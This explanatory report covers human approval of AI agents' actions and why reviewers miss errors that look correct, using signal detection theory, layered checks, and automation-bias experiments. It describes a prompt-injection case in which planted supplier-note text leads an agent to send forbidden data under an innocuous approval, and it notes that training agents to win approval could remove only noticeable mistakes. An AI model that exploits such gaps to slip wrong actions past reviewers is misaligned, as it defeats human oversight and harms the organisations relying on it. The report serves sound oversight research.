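# Errors that look correct and human approval of AI agents' actions

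## Approving an agent's action, and errors that look correct

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. There is no generally accepted definition, as the Singaporean regulator IMDA acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but most agents plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots, which use a language model but do not let it control a sequence of steps.

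Agents make mistakes, and people cannot always reverse the results, so developers often make the agent stop and ask a person for permission before it acts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them had such a stop. This safeguard works only if the person notices when an action is wrong. Some wrong actions are obvious, but others differ from the right action in one detail, which a careful reader may miss or the screen may not show.

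### What people approve, and what they see

The most common arrangement is the approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it happens. Prompts differ in how much they show. Wang and colleagues found some that ask whether to allow an action but give no context. Many coding agents print the raw command, which a programmer can judge but most other people cannot. A few products add an explanation of the risk. For file edits, some show a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old text with the new. Even an exact command can reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", a routine step in installing software. Whoever approves it also approves all the code in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

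In plan approval, a person accepts or rejects the agent's whole plan before work starts. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent normally reads files and writes a proposal but cannot edit the source code until the user accepts. Once the plan is ready, the user can let the work run under automated checks, review each edit by hand, or send the plan back, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. A written plan is much easier to read than forty commands, but it leaves out most of the details in which those commands could go wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers nonetheless treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

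A person can also approve an agent's work at the end, by checking the finished result. For code, this is usually a diff or a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a shared project. For research and web tasks, it is an answer together with a trace, the record of the agent's steps and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, an interface that offers all three kinds of approval and whose trace includes planned steps, individual actions, summaries and browser screenshots. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process had been "reasonable".

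Checking an agent's work at the end is a safeguard only if the result can wait. This works for code, which can stay unmerged for a week, but not for a payment, which has already left the account. A good result also doesn't show that the actions that led to it were acceptable. For this reason, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents, recommends that teams treat code review and action approval as separate checks.

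### Risk ratings

Nobody can review everything an agent does, so organisations give its actions risk ratings, which are scores or classes used to decide how to check an action or whether to allow it. A rating usually depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and whether anyone could undo it. OpenAI advises developers to rate each of an agent's tools low, medium or high by factors such as whether it can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can then trigger an automated check or referral to a person.

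*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical version with three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions, such as web searches, without interruption. For medium-risk actions, it notifies the user and allows a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. For high-risk, irreversible or costly actions, it waits for explicit approval. IMDA says some steps should need a person's approval even when the agent otherwise runs alone, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

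Increasingly, the sorting determines whether a person sees an action at all. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automated check would replace approval of each action as the default on most of its plans. In October it extended the change to most of its Claude apps. In its documentation, the company still warns users not to replace review of sensitive operations with this mode. If organisations follow that advice, people will answer fewer prompts, and a larger share of those prompts will concern actions where a mistake would be serious.

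None of the four factors that OpenAI lists covers how easily a reviewer would notice a mistake. Engineers in some older industries include this in their risk ratings as a detectability score, which rates how likely an error is to go unnoticed until it does harm.

### The supplier payment

Suppose a company's agent handles its bills. A supplier has delivered goods and sent a genuine invoice for $48,200. The agent proposes a payment with the correct supplier name, invoice number and amount, but the bank account belongs to someone else.

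The agent might have copied the account from an out-of-date record, or it might have read an email, forged to look like the supplier's, announcing new bank details. The second case would be prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. Either way, the reviewer sees an ordinary payment to a familiar supplier.

Suppose the same agent, asked to clear out old test data, proposes to delete the company's production database, the live database that holds customers' orders. This may well be the worse of the two mistakes. It is also a visible error, meaning a wrong action or output that carries a sign of failure or danger the reviewer can see without further checking. Here, the signs are the words "delete" and "production" in the request.

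Both proposals would probably rate as high risk under OpenAI's factors, since each changes something important, is hard to reverse and needs privileged access. Both would therefore go to a person for approval, on the assumption that the person is an equally good safeguard in each case. That assumption seems fair for the database but is doubtful for the payment.

The payment is an error that looks correct, meaning a wrong action or output that closely resembles the right one, given what the reviewer sees. The resemblance depends on the wrong action, the right action, and what the screen shows. If the prompt shows only the supplier's name and the amount, the right and wrong payments produce identical screens, and even a careful reviewer cannot tell them apart. If the prompt includes the account number, a reviewer can spot the error, but only by knowing the correct number or looking it up. If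 the prompt shows that the company has paid this supplier 31 times and never to this account, the error becomes visible.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested something close to this. In their leading example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the error occurred several steps earlier.

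Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them violations, on one of four screens. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of the violations. With a screen that restated the user's original restriction, gave the exact action and linked it to the earlier steps behind it, they approved 24.2%. Approval of legitimate requests fell only from 91.7% to 85.8%, so the fuller screen made many of the violations easier to catch and did not simply lead people to refuse everything. The participants were unpaid and only twenty used each screen, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the sample is unlikely to explain a gap of thirty points.

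### Three ways to miss an error

A reviewer who approves the wrong payment may have failed in different ways. She may have clicked approve without looking. She may have looked but missed the evidence, because she compared the amount with the invoice, confirmed that the goods arrived, and asked the agent whether the details were right, but never opened the supplier's bank record. Or she may have found the evidence and misread it, because she saw a different account number in the record, remembered an email about a change of bank, and concluded that the record was out of date.

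Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, give an idea of how often each happens, at least in programming. They had 36 people write short Python functions with a coding agent, and in some tasks they planted a defect that passed the automated checks on screen. In one, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

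The researchers traced 71 attempts at tasks with such defects, and 43 ended with the defect still in the code. In four of the 43, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it, so these do not count as misses here. In six of the other 39, the participant relied on the compulsory check alone. In 23, the participant did something more, such as asking the agent to check its own work, but did not target a particular risk. In five, the participant tested a sensible risk that was not the one that mattered. In these last two groups, which make up 28 of the 39 misses (72%), the participant looked but did not find the evidence. In the remaining five, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. The count of six who did not look may be a little high, since logs of actions may not show that someone sat still and read the code.

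Radiology has a similar scheme that is decades older. Harold Kundel and colleagues tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest x-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of misses the clinician never looked at the nodule, in 25% they looked at it briefly, and in 45% they looked at it for longer but still did not report it (Wu and Wolfe, 2019, *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*). The cutoff between a brief look and a long one was 600 milliseconds, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*.

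One likely reason the proportions differ from those in the programming study is that a nodule is already on the film for anyone who looks at the right spot, while the programmers had to think of the right test to produce their evidence. The supplier payment is more like the programming case, because the correct account number is in another system.

The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments on this subject. A reviewer who does not look at the action may approve a visible error as readily as one that looks correct. Her mistake shows that the approval step is weak, but it is poor evidence that she approved the error because it looked correct.

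Two well-known tendencies contribute to these failures. The first is automation bias, which means following an automated system's output and neglecting evidence against it. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as over-trust in a system that has performed reliably in the past. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to stay alert to it. Automation bias takes two forms. A person may follow wrong advice, as when the agent adds "supplier details verified" and the reviewer accepts this without checking. A person may also overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the payment software raises no alert and the reviewer assumes the payment is fine.

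Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt or warning that comes with repetition. It can develop without any particular trust in the agent, after a long run of prompts that turned out not to matter. Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts. Habituation mostly leads reviewers to stop looking. Automation bias can produce any of the three failures, including the last, because a reviewer who trusts the agent can easily explain away whatever does not fit.

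### What the evidence has to settle

Some mistakes are harder to spot than others, but whether that is a reason to change a risk rating depends on three questions.

Errors that look correct may not be a distinct hazard. Existing ratings might already cover them, or reviewers might miss them only through inattention. The useful measure is the miss rate, the share of errors shown to reviewers that they approve. A good test would use reviewers who are demonstrably paying attention and compare errors of similar severity that differ in how wrong they look. A higher miss rate for the errors that look correct would be good evidence that the hazard is distinct.

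It is unclear whether errors that look correct also tend to do more harm. A fraudster has the strongest incentive to disguise the most lucrative payment. But many destructive actions look destructive, and people who work with AI tools say they check more carefully when the stakes are high. Even if errors that look correct don't do more harm, their appearance still matters, because the expected loss from an error depends on how often reviewers miss it as well as on how much harm it does.

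An organisation rates a type of action, such as paying an invoice, before it knows whether any particular instance is wrong. It would have to predict how convincing the wrong instances will tend to be to a given set of reviewers using a given screen. The results of Dissanayake and colleagues are some reason for caution. They designed all their hidden defects to be hard to notice, but participants resolved 8% of them in one task and 75% in another. Their pilot had not revealed this difference.

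## What probability theory says about errors that reviewers miss

The risk of an action that nobody reviews is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. If a person reviews the action, only the errors they approve do harm, so the risk must also be multiplied by the miss rate, which is the share of errors the reviewer approves. Including the miss rate can change which of two risks is larger. The inputs to the worked examples that follow are illustrative and have not been measured on a real agent.

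### The loss that remains after review

The expected loss after review is the chance of an error, times the loss if the error goes ahead, times the miss rate.

Suppose that 1% of the billing agent's proposed deletions are wrong, that each wrong deletion causes a loss of 100 units, and that reviewers miss 20% of them. The expected loss after review is 0.01 × 100 × 0.2, or 0.2 units per proposed deletion. If 1% of its proposed payments are also wrong, each wrong payment causes a loss of 40 units, and reviewers miss 90% of them, the expected loss is 0.01 × 40 × 0.9, or 0.36 units per proposed payment. Payments are then the bigger risk after review, although deletions would be the bigger risk without it, because reviewers miss wrong payments 4.5 times as often and a wrong deletion causes only 2.5 times as much loss.

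The same inputs also give the value of the review, which is the expected loss it prevents. This equals the chance of an error, times the loss the error would cause, times the catch rate (the share of errors that reviewers stop).

| | Database deletion | Supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without review | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 90% |
| Expected loss after review | 0.20 | 0.36 |
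| Loss that review prevents | 0.80 | 0.04 |

An error that looks correct can therefore leave a high remaining risk that asking a person does little to reduce. A company that responded to the remaining loss of 0.36 by adding a second prompt of the same kind would probably gain little. If showing the reviewer the bank account's history instead cut the miss rate to 20%, the remaining loss would fall to 0.08.

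Review also has a cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads financial documents. The software should ask a person to check a field only if the check would reduce the expected loss by more than the check costs. If each review costs 0.1 units, it is worth asking about deletions but not about payments.

By this reasoning, a reviewer can be right to check nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer in 540 separate sessions. Checking a whole draft took nine three-minute lookups and a missed error wasted ten hours, so a full check saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched from one to the other near that break-even rate. At a stated error rate of 5%, it checked every line in 54%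 of sessions. It caught the error wherever it checked. Unlike a person approving an agent's payments, though, the reviewer had been told the error rate.

The miss rate is probably the hardest input to obtain, and results can depend heavily on the value assumed for it. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 policies for deciding when a company's agents should refer work to a person. When the assumed success rate of human review rose from 80% to 85%, the number that qualified rose from 318 to 472, with no change in the agents' performance. Asking reviewers how confident they feel may not help much in estimating the miss rate. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, confidence was about the same across tasks, although detection of the defects varied substantially.

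### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to refuse

A miss rate depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrong actions from right ones and how ready she is to refuse. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, separates these two factors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to human oversight of AI, where the signals are cues that something is wrong. The reviewer needs access to those cues in time and the ability to recognise them.

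We can model each proposal as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong actions give more evidence on average than correct ones, but the amount varies within each group and the ranges overlap. The reviewer refuses any proposal whose evidence is above a threshold. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her criterion is the position of the threshold, and a higher criterion means that she needs more evidence before she refuses.

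Both can be calculated from two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong actions she refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions she refuses. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas, where z converts a proportion into standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

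criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Both rates matter because a test that counted only hits would give full marks to someone who refused everything.

In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people judged requests on four different screens. Applying the formulas to the overall approval rates gives a sensitivity of about 1.26 with the conventional prompt and 1.77 with the fuller screen. The criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.19. The fuller screen seems to have helped people distinguish violations from acceptable requests and also made them readier to refuse. These figures are rough because they pool different people and different requests.

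The theory also lets us define "looks correct" more exactly, as having a low d′. A reviewer who refuses 5% of correct actions will miss about 20% of errors with a d′ of 2.5 and about 90% of errors with a d′ of 0.36. If the screens for the right and wrong payments are identical, d′ is zero and she will miss 95% of the wrong payments.

Telling her to be stricter would be a poor remedy. With a d′ of 0.36, she would have to refuse about 68% of correct payments to catch 80% of the errors. Correct payments greatly outnumber wrong ones, so if each needless refusal costs 1 unit, refusing even 5% of correct payments costs about 0.05 units per proposal, more than the 0.04 that the review saves.

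Given those costs, a reviewer who set her threshold to minimise total loss would approve about 99% of the wrong payments. With so little evidence on the screen, approving nearly everything would be her best policy. A high miss rate is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is lazy or biased, and may be stronger evidence about the information the organisation has given her.

### Why people miss rare errors

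When errors are rare, a given piece of suspicious evidence is more likely to be a false alarm, so a sensible reviewer demands more evidence before reporting an error and misses a larger share of the errors that do occur. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an x-ray of a bag.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first reported the low prevalence effect in 2005. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. WBUR (2011) reports an example from a talk by Wolfe, in which a typical participant misses about four of 20 bags containing weapons when they are in a pile of 40, but eight or nine when the same 20 are in a pile of 1,000.

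How often each kind of target appears also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a luggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If this carries over to approvals, a reviewer who often catches wrong amounts may still miss a wrong bank account because she has rarely seen one.

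The best summary of this research is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (an effect on the criterion of −1.80, where 0.8 is conventionally large), but their ability to tell targets from other items (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. The true effect on the criterion may be somewhat smaller than the average, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

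Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts when people were told after each trial whether they were right, probably because they learn from a long run of "correct, nothing there" how rare targets are. Without feedback, some experiments found no shift, and in tasks where people sort items into categories, it sometimes reversed, with people applying a rare category more broadly. People who approve an agent's actions are rarely told whether each decision was right, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect than in many laboratory experiments. But if an approved payment goes through and nobody complains, the reviewer may take that as a sign that she was right.

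Researchers disagree somewhat about what causes these misses, which affects what would help. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials and attributes the misses mainly to lapses of attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that such misses "can be readily abated" when people can correct their answers. If many misses are hasty clicks, a chance to cancel an approval would prevent some of them, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who looked carefully at a payment and found it convincing.

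Rarity should increase misses of visible errors more than misses of errors that look correct. If it raises the reviewer's threshold by half a standard deviation, her miss rate rises from 20% to 36% for visible errors (d′ of 2.5), but only from 90% to 96% for errors that look correct (d′ of 0.36), because she was already missing most of those. So the low-prevalence effect is a good reason to distrust approval steps in general, but it doesn't explain why some errors are so much harder to catch than others.

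The calculations so far treat the reviewer's effort as fixed, but she decides how long to spend on each item after forming a first impression of its risk. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time a check takes against the expected loss from a missed error. Her best choice is to skip the check if the perceived risk is below a threshold, and otherwise to spend more time the higher the perceived risk. An error that looks correct seems low-risk at first, so it may go unchecked even if a short check would have exposed it. The threshold is lower when the possible loss is larger, but this helps only if she knows how large the loss could be.

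### How earlier checks change the mix of errors

Before a reviewer sees an action, the agent has often tested its own work, and other software may have screened it. These checks can remove most errors and still leave the ones that reviewers are worst at catching.

Suppose an agent makes 20 errors, of which 15 are visible and 5 are convincing, meaning that they look correct. The agent's own checks remove 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the convincing ones, which leaves 1.5 visible and 4.5 convincing errors on average. The reviewer misses 20% of the remaining visible errors and 80% of the remaining convincing ones, so she approves 0.3 visible and 3.6 convincing errors on average. Convincing errors therefore make up 92% of the errors she approves, although they were only 25% of the errors the agent made.

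The checks are still worth having, since without them she would have approved seven errors instead of 3.9. But they make her record look much worse, because she misses 65% of the six errors that remain, whereas she would have missed 35% of the original 20. She is no less skilled or careful than before. The checks also make errors rarer in her queue. If the 20 errors were among 1,000 actions, the share of wrong actions falls from 2% to about 0.6%, which may raise her threshold for refusing an action.

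In this example, 19.5% of all errors get past both the agent's checks and the reviewer. The usual argument for several layers of checking assumes that their miss rates multiply. The agent's checks let through 30% of all errors and the reviewer would miss 35% of all errors, so that assumption gives only 10.5%. The difference is the covariance between the two miss rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out this result for AI systems that write and test software. The result goes back to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that even independently developed programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them.

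Measurements of automated checks show the same problem. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested AI judges, which are language models that decide whether to allow an agent's action. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked, and 5.2% got past both, whereas multiplying their miss rates predicts 1.1%. A judge paired with a set of fixed rules did about as well as multiplication predicts. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) found that more security flaws escaped every AI reviewer than chance would explain. Neither study could isolate the cause, and neither measured how often people and automated checks miss the same errors. Yang also did not test the checks against an attacker who adapts to them.

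Individual people show a similar pattern. *Errors in visual search* describes a test in which researchers show someone the same display twice. If misses are random, the share of displays missed both times should equal the two miss rates multiplied together. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that, in one version of this test, people missed the same target on both viewings 12.8% of the time, almost twice the 6.8% predicted by chance. Asking the same reviewer to look again may therefore help less than it would if misses were random.

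The covariance can also be negative, and designers should want it to be. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) used the same mathematics to study software that helps clinicians find breast cancer on x-rays. They raised the possibility that a tool that performs worse alone could help the team more if it catches the cases people miss.

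For example, the agent's checks could be replaced with one that removes only 10% of the visible errors but 90% of the convincing ones, perhaps by comparing every bank account with the supplier's record. This check removes six of the 20 errors instead of 14, so it looks much weaker. But although the reviewer now has more errors to refuse, nearly all of them are visible, so she approves 3.1 errors (2.7 visible and 0.4 convincing), compared with 3.9 before.

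Improving the original checks would achieve less, because even if they removed every visible error, the reviewer would still approve 3.6 convincing ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) builds the same limit into its simulation of checks on food-assistance payments in the United States, where even perfect detection of the errors that AI can flag does nothing to reduce the types it can't detect. Training an agent to win human approval could in principle act as another such filter, by removing the mistakes that people notice.

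### Whether reviewers approve the most harmful errors

Convincing errors may make up most of the errors that reviewers approve without being the most harmful. Testing whether approved errors are unusually harmful requires comparing their average severity with that of all errors.

Each error counts towards the approved group in proportion to its miss rate. An error that reviewers miss 90% of the time therefore has three times the weight of an equally common one that they miss 30% of the time. Working out the weighted average gives:

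average severity of approved errors = average severity of all errors + (covariance of severity and miss rate ÷ average miss rate)

In a simple example, two errors are equally common. One has severity 10 and a miss rate of 0.9, and the other has severity 2 and a miss rate of 0.3. The average severity is 6, the average miss rate is 0.6, and the average of severity times miss rate is (9 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 4.8. The covariance of severity and miss rate is therefore 4.8 − 6 × 0.6 = 1.2. Dividing it by the average miss rate gives 2, so approved errors have an average severity of 6 + 2 = 8, compared with 6 for all errors.

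This is a special case of Price's equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives it for two groups, usually parents and offspring. Here all the errors are the parents and the approved errors are the offspring. An error's relative fitness is its miss rate divided by the average miss rate. The full equation has another term for traits that change between parent and offspring, but approving an error doesn't change its severity, so that term is zero. Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity. It holds for any data, so it can't be used to predict whether the covariance is positive or negative.

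For the deletion and the payment, it is negative. If the two errors are equally common, their average severity is 70, but those that reviewers approve average about 51 because reviewers tend to catch the worse error. The payment still accounts for 64% of the loss that remains after review.

The fraudster's incentive to disguise the most lucrative payments is one reason to expect a positive covariance. Automated checks may increase it by stopping severe errors that look dangerous, so that the severe errors that reach a person mostly look ordinary. Complicated actions may also be both harder to check and more harmful when they go wrong. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, AI reviewers found 69.6% of flaws caused by code in one file, but 38.5% of those spread over five or more. These detection rates don't establish whether the spread-out flaws would do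 more harm.

There are also reasons to expect a negative covariance. Reviewers probably look harder when they can see that the stakes are high. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, which suggests that people can direct some of their attention to what matters most. Severity can also be a sign of error. A payment of $4.8 million to a supplier that normally charges $48,000 is much worse than a payment of $52,000, and much easier to notice.

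Within the same company, the covariance between an error's severity and its chance of approval can be positive for one type of action and negative across all errors. The overall covariance is the sum of a part between types of action and a part within types, and these can have opposite signs. For example, wrong deletions may be more severe and easier to spot than wrong payments, while the largest fraudulent payments are the best disguised. A study of payments alone would then find that reviewers tend to approve the most harmful errors, but a study of everything the agent did could find the reverse.

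## Experiments on people following wrong automated advice

The miss rates in the worked examples above were invented, but psychologists have measured real ones since the 1990s. They usually give people a decision aid that is deliberately made wrong on a few occasions, and count how often people follow the wrong advice. Approving an agent's action is a similar task, since the agent's proposal is in effect advice about what to do. But nearly all of these experiments compare wrong advice with right advice or no advice, and very few compare convincing errors with unconvincing ones.

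### The simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

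The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average (41%), while participants without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid gave a wrong directive on another six occasions, and participants followed 3.92 of these on average (65%). Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but the average of 2.44 missed events implies 59%. The aid still helped overall, since the students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

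Participants could have caught each of these errors by glancing at the right gauge, so they were close to visible errors. The experiment is good evidence that people miss plain errors when they rely on an aid. It doesn't show whether they would have missed subtler errors more often, and it can't show whether participants never looked at the gauge or looked and still followed the aid.

On average, participants guessed that 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when 94% were, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Those who thought the aid made more errors tended to follow fewer wrong directives (a correlation of −0.44), but a general suspicion that a system makes mistakes is apparently a weak substitute for checking each case.

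Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no detectable effect, and neither did adding a second crew member or telling participants in training that they must check every directive. Participants who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after the standard training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. These were students in a laboratory with nothing at stake, but adding "please check carefully" to a company's approval prompts would probably have little effect.

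Two reviews then shaped later work. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in 2010 that over-reliance affects experts as well as novices and arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Kate Goddard and colleagues published a review in 2012 that focused on healthcare and, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, found conflicting results on how experience affects reliance. Clinicians who are confident in their own decisions rely less on technology, but familiarity with a system can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept its output.

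### Radiologists and physicians

More recent experiments test professionals on tasks closer to their real work. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast x-rays) on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

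The gap is very large, but wrong advice may not account for all of it. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures, and some of the 12 images may have been hard to grade even without AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of AI and diagnosis, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. But people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so readers could miss a larger share of the AI's errors at a more realistic rate.

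In an eye-tracking study from July 2026, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Their rate of eye fixations changed much less, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. They seem to have kept looking at the images but become less willing to call something a cancer, although these averages don't show whether they looked at the cancer itself.

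The tool's false alarms had no such effect. On the 14 cases where it marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. Readers can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but they have nothing to check when the tool fails to mark something. This resembles the difference between a visible error and one that looks correct, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of cases used different images and differed in difficulty.

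Language models give advice in a more persuasive form, as a written argument for a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI, worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received these unaltered, while the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

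Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given some flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. Half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, so the effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than the difference in averages. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

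NEJM Clinician describes the danger as a "fluency trap", but the trial varied only whether errors were present, not how fluently they were worded. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but notes that none of the studies in the review tested this directly. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, which suggests that the content of the advice may matter more than its source.

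A follow-up trial came closer to varying how convincing an error looks. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT recommendations for six cases, three of them with deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

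A red light beside a recommendation makes an error that looks correct easier to notice without changing the recommendation's wording. If that is why the scores rose, the trial is evidence that appearance matters. But the physicians received the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they share ChatGPT's weaknesses, they will put a green light beside the errors physicians most need to be warned about.

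### Typing mistakes, wrong cells and broken rules

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on errors that look correct, although the study had a different purpose. In it, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that had supposedly been extracted by AI from tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table, a suggested figure and the rules for what counted as correct. Everyone judged the same ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

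Participants caught 82% of the wrong suggestions that contained a typing mistake, such as two confused digits. They caught about 77% of those that gave a figure from the table but for the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of those that broke one of the rules, where spotting the error required understanding what the figure meant.

Inattention does not explain that pattern well, because the same people judged all the tables, and anyone too careless to notice a broken rule should also have missed the typing mistakes. Participants spent about 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. Across all ten, they spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so the wrong suggestions do not seem to have prompted a longer look.

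Simple deference to the AI doesn't explain the results well either. In one table the suggested figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants got it right, so most rejected a correct suggestion. People who accepted whatever the AI proposed would have done very well on that table. More likely, participants couldn't tell correct figures from incorrect ones when the difference depended on a rule they didn't fully understand, a problem known in signal detection theory as low sensitivity.

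Beck and colleagues did not set out to test this, and they did not randomly vary the kind of error within the same table. Because there were so few wrong suggestions, other features of the tables could explain part of the difference. It is also unclear whether the rule-breaking figures were convincing or whether participants lacked the knowledge to recognize them as wrong. This distinction may not matter much for predicting how many errors get through, since whether an error looks correct depends on the reviewer. It does affect the remedy, because a clearer screen would help if the figures were convincing, while a better-informed reviewer would help if participants lacked the knowledge.

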